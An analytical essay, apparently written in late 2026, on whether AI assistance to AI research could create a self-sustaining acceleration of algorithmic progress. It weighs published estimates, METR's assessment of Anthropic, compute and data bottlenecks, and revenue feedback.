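λ is the percentage by which yearly improvements rise when research effort, R, rises by 1 per cent, and φ is the corresponding percentage for the efficiency already reached, A. Dividing yearly improvements by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to R^λ × A^(φ − 1). If φ is below one, this growth rate falls as A rises, so research effort has to keep growing to hold it steady. It stays steady when λ times the growth rate of R equals (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A.

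The ratio λ/(1 − φ), called the return to research, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort permanently rises by 1 per cent. When growth is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R, so researchers can estimate it from past growth rates without knowing λ or φ.

AI adds two links, from efficiency to capability and from capability back to research effort. Each link has its own elasticity, and the loop is as strong as the product of all three. Progress accelerates by itself if

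return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

### The published estimate

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. They use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, the first stage of training, triples every year, which is about as fast as staff numbers and the supply of AI chips have each grown.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them gives a slope of 6.5, so 1 per cent more computing power adds about 0.065 points. They assume that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds the same amount.

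They have almost no evidence for the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be. It must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

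Fifteen per cent is the threshold because, at that level, each gain in efficiency eventually produces another of the same size. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points, which adds about 1 per cent to research effort, and that eventually adds another 1 per cent to efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. They assume that AI made no difference to engineers' productivity then, and use the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff poll as the value for Opus 4.8. That gives ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point, which does not meet the condition.

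With these values, the product of the three terms is 0.56. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.56 per cent, then 0.32 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. A loop of this strength fails the test, but in the long run it would still make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without AI, given the same growth in researchers and experiments. The speed-up levels off unless something else grows faster.

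### How fragile the estimate is

METR, in its note on the paper, calls the calibration "very loose". The figure of 0.087 is probably too high as an average. Anthropic itself thinks the fourfold gain is an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give 0.043 per point. Kwa's simplest estimate, a 2.8-fold gain, would give 0.065. These figures cover only researchers' labour, but research effort also includes computing power. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, even a fourfold gain would give 0.048.

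The recent figure could also be higher than the average over all 16 points. If the first eight points added nothing and the next eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 0.17, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

A related objection is that no scale of AI capability has equal units, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. Unlike a degree of temperature, a point on an index may not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Rescaling the whole index would not affect the test, because doubling the number of points would halve one term and double another. Uneven points do affect it, because the slope of 6.5 comes from many models over a long period, while the productivity gain comes from a few recent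 ones.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, partly because some cover only pretraining and others all of training. Cunningham and colleagues list frontier estimates of 3 to 10 times a year, apart from one of 2.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates about 6 times a year. The table applies the formula to some of these estimates. Only the first row is Cunningham and colleagues' own calculation.

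| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research inputs | Return to research | Threshold per index point | Is 0.087 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 0.154 | No |
| 6 times | 3 times | 1.6 | 0.094 | Not quite |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 0.073 | Yes |
| 10 times | 5 times | 1.4 | 0.108 | No |

The last row matters because research inputs may now be growing faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that the share of its research computing used by coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If the same progress takes much more effort, the return to research is lower. The share may have started very small, though, and OpenAI has not said how large it is.

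### How much progress comes from algorithms

The table changes one estimate at a time, but the estimates depend on each other. With a slope of 6.5, a tenfold rise in efficiency each year would add 15 points a year to the index before counting any extra computing power. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by only 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Either efficiency has grown less than tenfold a year or the slope is below 6.5, so the threshold of 0.073 is probably too low.

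A simpler version of the calculation avoids this problem. The return to research times the slope equals the index points that better algorithms add each year divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If inputs triple every year, their growth rate is ln(3), or 1.1. At 0.087 per point, the condition holds if algorithms add more than about 12.7 points a year, roughly nine tenths of the 14.

*My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress. If so, the threshold would be between 0.10 and 0.13, and even the fourfold estimate would fall short of it.

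Anthropic's recent statements suggest that algorithmic progress accounts for a higher share. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He adds that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, also credits better algorithms with much of the recent gain, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

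If outsiders have overestimated the computing power behind recent models, they have attributed some gains to computing that came from algorithms. If nearly all of the 14 points came from algorithms, the threshold would be about 0.08. A fourfold productivity gain would just pass it, but a twofold gain would still fall far short. Anthropic may also be unusual. Our World in Data estimates about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at least nine times as many as for most of the 2026 Claude models.

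Kaplan also published a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI had released its own curve in November. These curves don't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from more computing power. If the companies also published the computing power behind each point, outsiders could estimate algorithmic progress much more reliably, at least for pretraining.

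### A doubling at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much progress has sped up at the company. It draws on interviews with about 15 employees and internal data on benchmarks, staffing and computing. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

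The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, without AI's help progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI raises it by another two thirds.

A loop that fails the test could still produce METR's figures, since a product of 0.56 would eventually more than double the pace. The figures are also close to Anthropic's early-warning threshold, an AI-caused doubling of the pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

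Readers can't check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the estimates of algorithmic progress needed for the growth model. METR took no payment from Anthropic. It says that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain about how to interpret much of this evidence.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a November 2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). When reasoning models arrived in 2024, OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast, but Anthropic's did not speed up in the same way until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were still too weak. Anthropic's speedup could therefore be the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

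METR's result for the whole industry fits this explanation fairly well. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise dates the industry's acceleration, of about 90 per cent, to April 2024. Todd also suggested that Anthropic's scores had jumped earlier because the company was catching up or had made an unusually large increase in training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

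METR and nostalgebraist could both be right if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI assistance now sustains it. Scores over the next year or two should help distinguish between the two causes. With a late gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's scores would rise along a steeper but straight line, then perhaps more slowly once the gain ran out. With a feedback loop above the threshold, the line should keep getting steeper.

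### Whether computing power limits the loop

The more easily AI researchers' work can replace computing power, the less a shortage of chips for experiments would hold them back. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily one can replace the other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became far cheaper relative to staff. If companies responded by buying much more computing per employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

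Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution at 2.58, which means that researchers and computing can easily replace each other. But the largest models were growing, which made near-full-size experiments more expensive. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest model needs 100 times as much, a full-size experiment costs ten times more. When they counted these experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

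The two results lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI that can fully replace human researchers could cause an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above one, an explosion requires λ + φ to exceed one, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If the elasticity is below one, φ alone must exceed one, which would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

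The data are too weak to choose between the two results. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The companies don't publish their research computing, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much of its research and development computing that year on experiments as on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect either estimate if the true ratio was constant, but it could badly distort the second if the true ratio changed over the years.

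The disagreement is about how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. If they predict it well, AI researchers can make a lot of progress with a limited supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could resolve the disagreement by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

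### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Estimates of past algorithmic progress may also exaggerate what AI could achieve without more chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the study estimates that pretraining progresses by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the frontier but only 1.5 at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could slow algorithmic progress as well.

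Davidson (2026) accepts the objection in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but thinks the effect is small. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 calculations and another in 2026 with three times as many. The 2025 algorithms would need 10^26 calculations to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient.

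Part of that gain depends on the larger training run. To exclude that part, the company could train a model with the 2026 algorithms but only 10^25 calculations. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 calculations to match that model, the gain at constant scale is 2.5 times. With inputs tripling, this correction would raise the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' formula from 0.14 to 0.18 per point.

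The correction would be much larger if a company measured an improvement years after discovering it, when training runs had grown a thousandfold. Davidson guesses that companies compare new algorithms with those from a few months earlier, so training runs have grown little in between. Only the companies can confirm this, and he asks them to publish results for new algorithms at the old scale.

Researchers may also have found so many large-scale improvements because those were the ones they needed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company whose computing budget keeps growing has little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of a small one. If chips became scarce, companies could have their human or AI researchers look for such algorithms. Nobody knows how many there are to find, though academic laboratories with small budgets already do some of this work.

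### Data

Much of what counts as algorithmic progress is better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models by combining publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years, then compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score 12-fold and better methods cut it 3.7-fold, for a combined reduction of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

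If the same holds for frontier models, the loop could weaken, because companies can filter the internet only so many times. Patel and Han give reasons to doubt this. Careful data selection may help large models less than small ones, because large models can learn from almost anything, while small models have little room for poor data. The 3.7-fold figure also leaves out the main benefit of better methods, which was to make very large training runs possible. The experiment did not test synthetic data, which AI companies use widely.

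Data work might also suit automated researchers. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements to datasets are the kind an automated researcher could find by training models on different data and checking which does better. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could help design environments for reinforcement learning, where the supply of new data is easier to expand. AI could therefore speed up the data part of the loop, as long as the experiments don't use too much computing.

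### Short spurts and narrow gains

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect could end abruptly. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and making it 100 times as efficient raises overall efficiency only 2-fold.

METR found a similar slowdown when it gave agents money to spend on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. They suggest that agents quickly find the easy improvements but can't make the harder ones. Contributors to the same project estimated that each further 1 per cent of speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents' curve comes from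 a single attempt, and better models may make more progress before levelling off.

A lasting acceleration could still be narrow, because sustaining it requires only the abilities that help improve algorithms. AI could keep getting better at optimising code and solving mathematical problems, where a computer can check the answer, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration would then hold for algorithms but not for the economy.

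METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same limitation because it covers well-specified tasks. Narrow gains could still lead to broader ones. For example, AI that is good only at optimisation might discover a way for models to learn from far less data, which would help with nearly everything.

### Delays and other laboratories

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches nearly the same condition with an idea from the study of epidemics. A disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average. Burtsev's reproduction number for AI is

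χ × a / σ

Here, a is how much a gain in capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that increase that survives review, testing and the other steps before the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. Small gains grow from one generation of models to the next if the result is above one, and fade if it is below. The product of 0.56 in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate can be read the same way.

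In Burtsev's model, more staff or computing power can speed up research without changing the number. A company's number can also rise above 1 before anybody notices, because the extra growth is tiny at first.

The model also includes the delay between a gain in capability and its effect on the next model. However fast the research goes, an advantage can't grow faster than ln(n)/τ, where n is the reproduction number and τ is the delay. With n = 1.2 and a delay of six months, an advantage takes at least 1.9 years to double. Halving the delay halves that time. Companies could therefore slow the loop by waiting longer between models, much as Anthropic's 14-day rule does on a very small scale. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses another source of delay, the limits on how much research can be done in parallel.

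Burtsev also shows that a group of companies can pass the threshold when none of them does alone. For example, suppose a gain of 1 in either of two identical laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.7 in its own next round and 0.4 in the other's, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Each laboratory has a reproduction number of 0.7 alone, but together they have 1.1, which is above the threshold. An estimate based on one company's productivity could therefore understate the loop's strength. Anthropic seems to take such transfers seriously, since it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers.

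As a technology approaches its limits, σ rises and the reproduction number eventually falls below one again. Burtsev therefore expects any self-amplifying period to end unless a new approach creates more room for improvement. The model does not predict when such a period would end, and its numerical scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts.

### How revenue adds to the loop

The calculations so far hold computing power fixed, but better models also attract more customers. Companies can spend the added revenue on chips for larger training runs, which produce better models. This second loop doesn't require AI to do any research. Growing sales of coding tools already pay for some of the computing used to develop the next models.

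Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their condition. Some of the new computing power goes into training, which raises capability directly, and some goes into experiments and agents, which speed up research. The contributions from these two uses and from the original loop through algorithms must add up to more than one.

A rough calculation suggests that the economic loop could push the total above one. The product of 0.56 is 0.44 short of that. The calculation assumes that spending on every kind of computing grows in line with revenue, that chip prices don't change, and that computing makes up half of research effort. An index point that raises revenue by x per cent then adds 0.065x through training and half as much through research, so the total passes one when x is about 4.5.

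Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has actually grown about threefold a year, which looks fast enough at first sight. If better models caused all of that growth, a rise of 14 index points a year would mean about 8 per cent more revenue per point. But some of the growth came from customers who were only starting to use models that already existed. AI companies also get much of their money from investors rather than customers, and chips become more expensive if every company tries to buy more at once.

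*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the loop of AI improving AI across the whole economy, where progress in one kind of research speeds up others. Better software speeds up chip design, for example, and higher output pays for more research of every kind. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.

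No real economy can grow infinitely, so the result means only that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it. The result also assumes full automation of software research, which no company has reached. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough, but that speed is a strong assumption.

The economic loop is also slower than the algorithmic one because it requires building factories, power stations and data centres. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests five to 20 years for such loops, compared with a few months for algorithms alone. Local opposition could slow the economic loop further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

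### Forecasts of an acceleration

Most forecasters who have given a probability think a large acceleration is possible but unlikely within a few years. In a small METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective computing power, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, gave 8 per cent. These forecasts predate the best coding agents, and the participants might well give higher figures now.

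Clark's forecast of a model that fully trains its own successor by the end of 2028 is about autonomy, not speed, so someone could consistently accept both it and the experts' 20 per cent, even though his forecast sounds far bolder.

Estimates of how much AI currently speeds up AI development also differ. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up at 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times for overall AI progress. METR's later assessment implies a larger effect at Anthropic. Todd concluded that Anthropic's researchers had probably not become productive enough to start a feedback loop.

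METR's assessment gives some reason to expect more acceleration soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. If they are right, each new model should contribute more to research, and the average of 9 per cent per index point will be a poor guide to the next few models.
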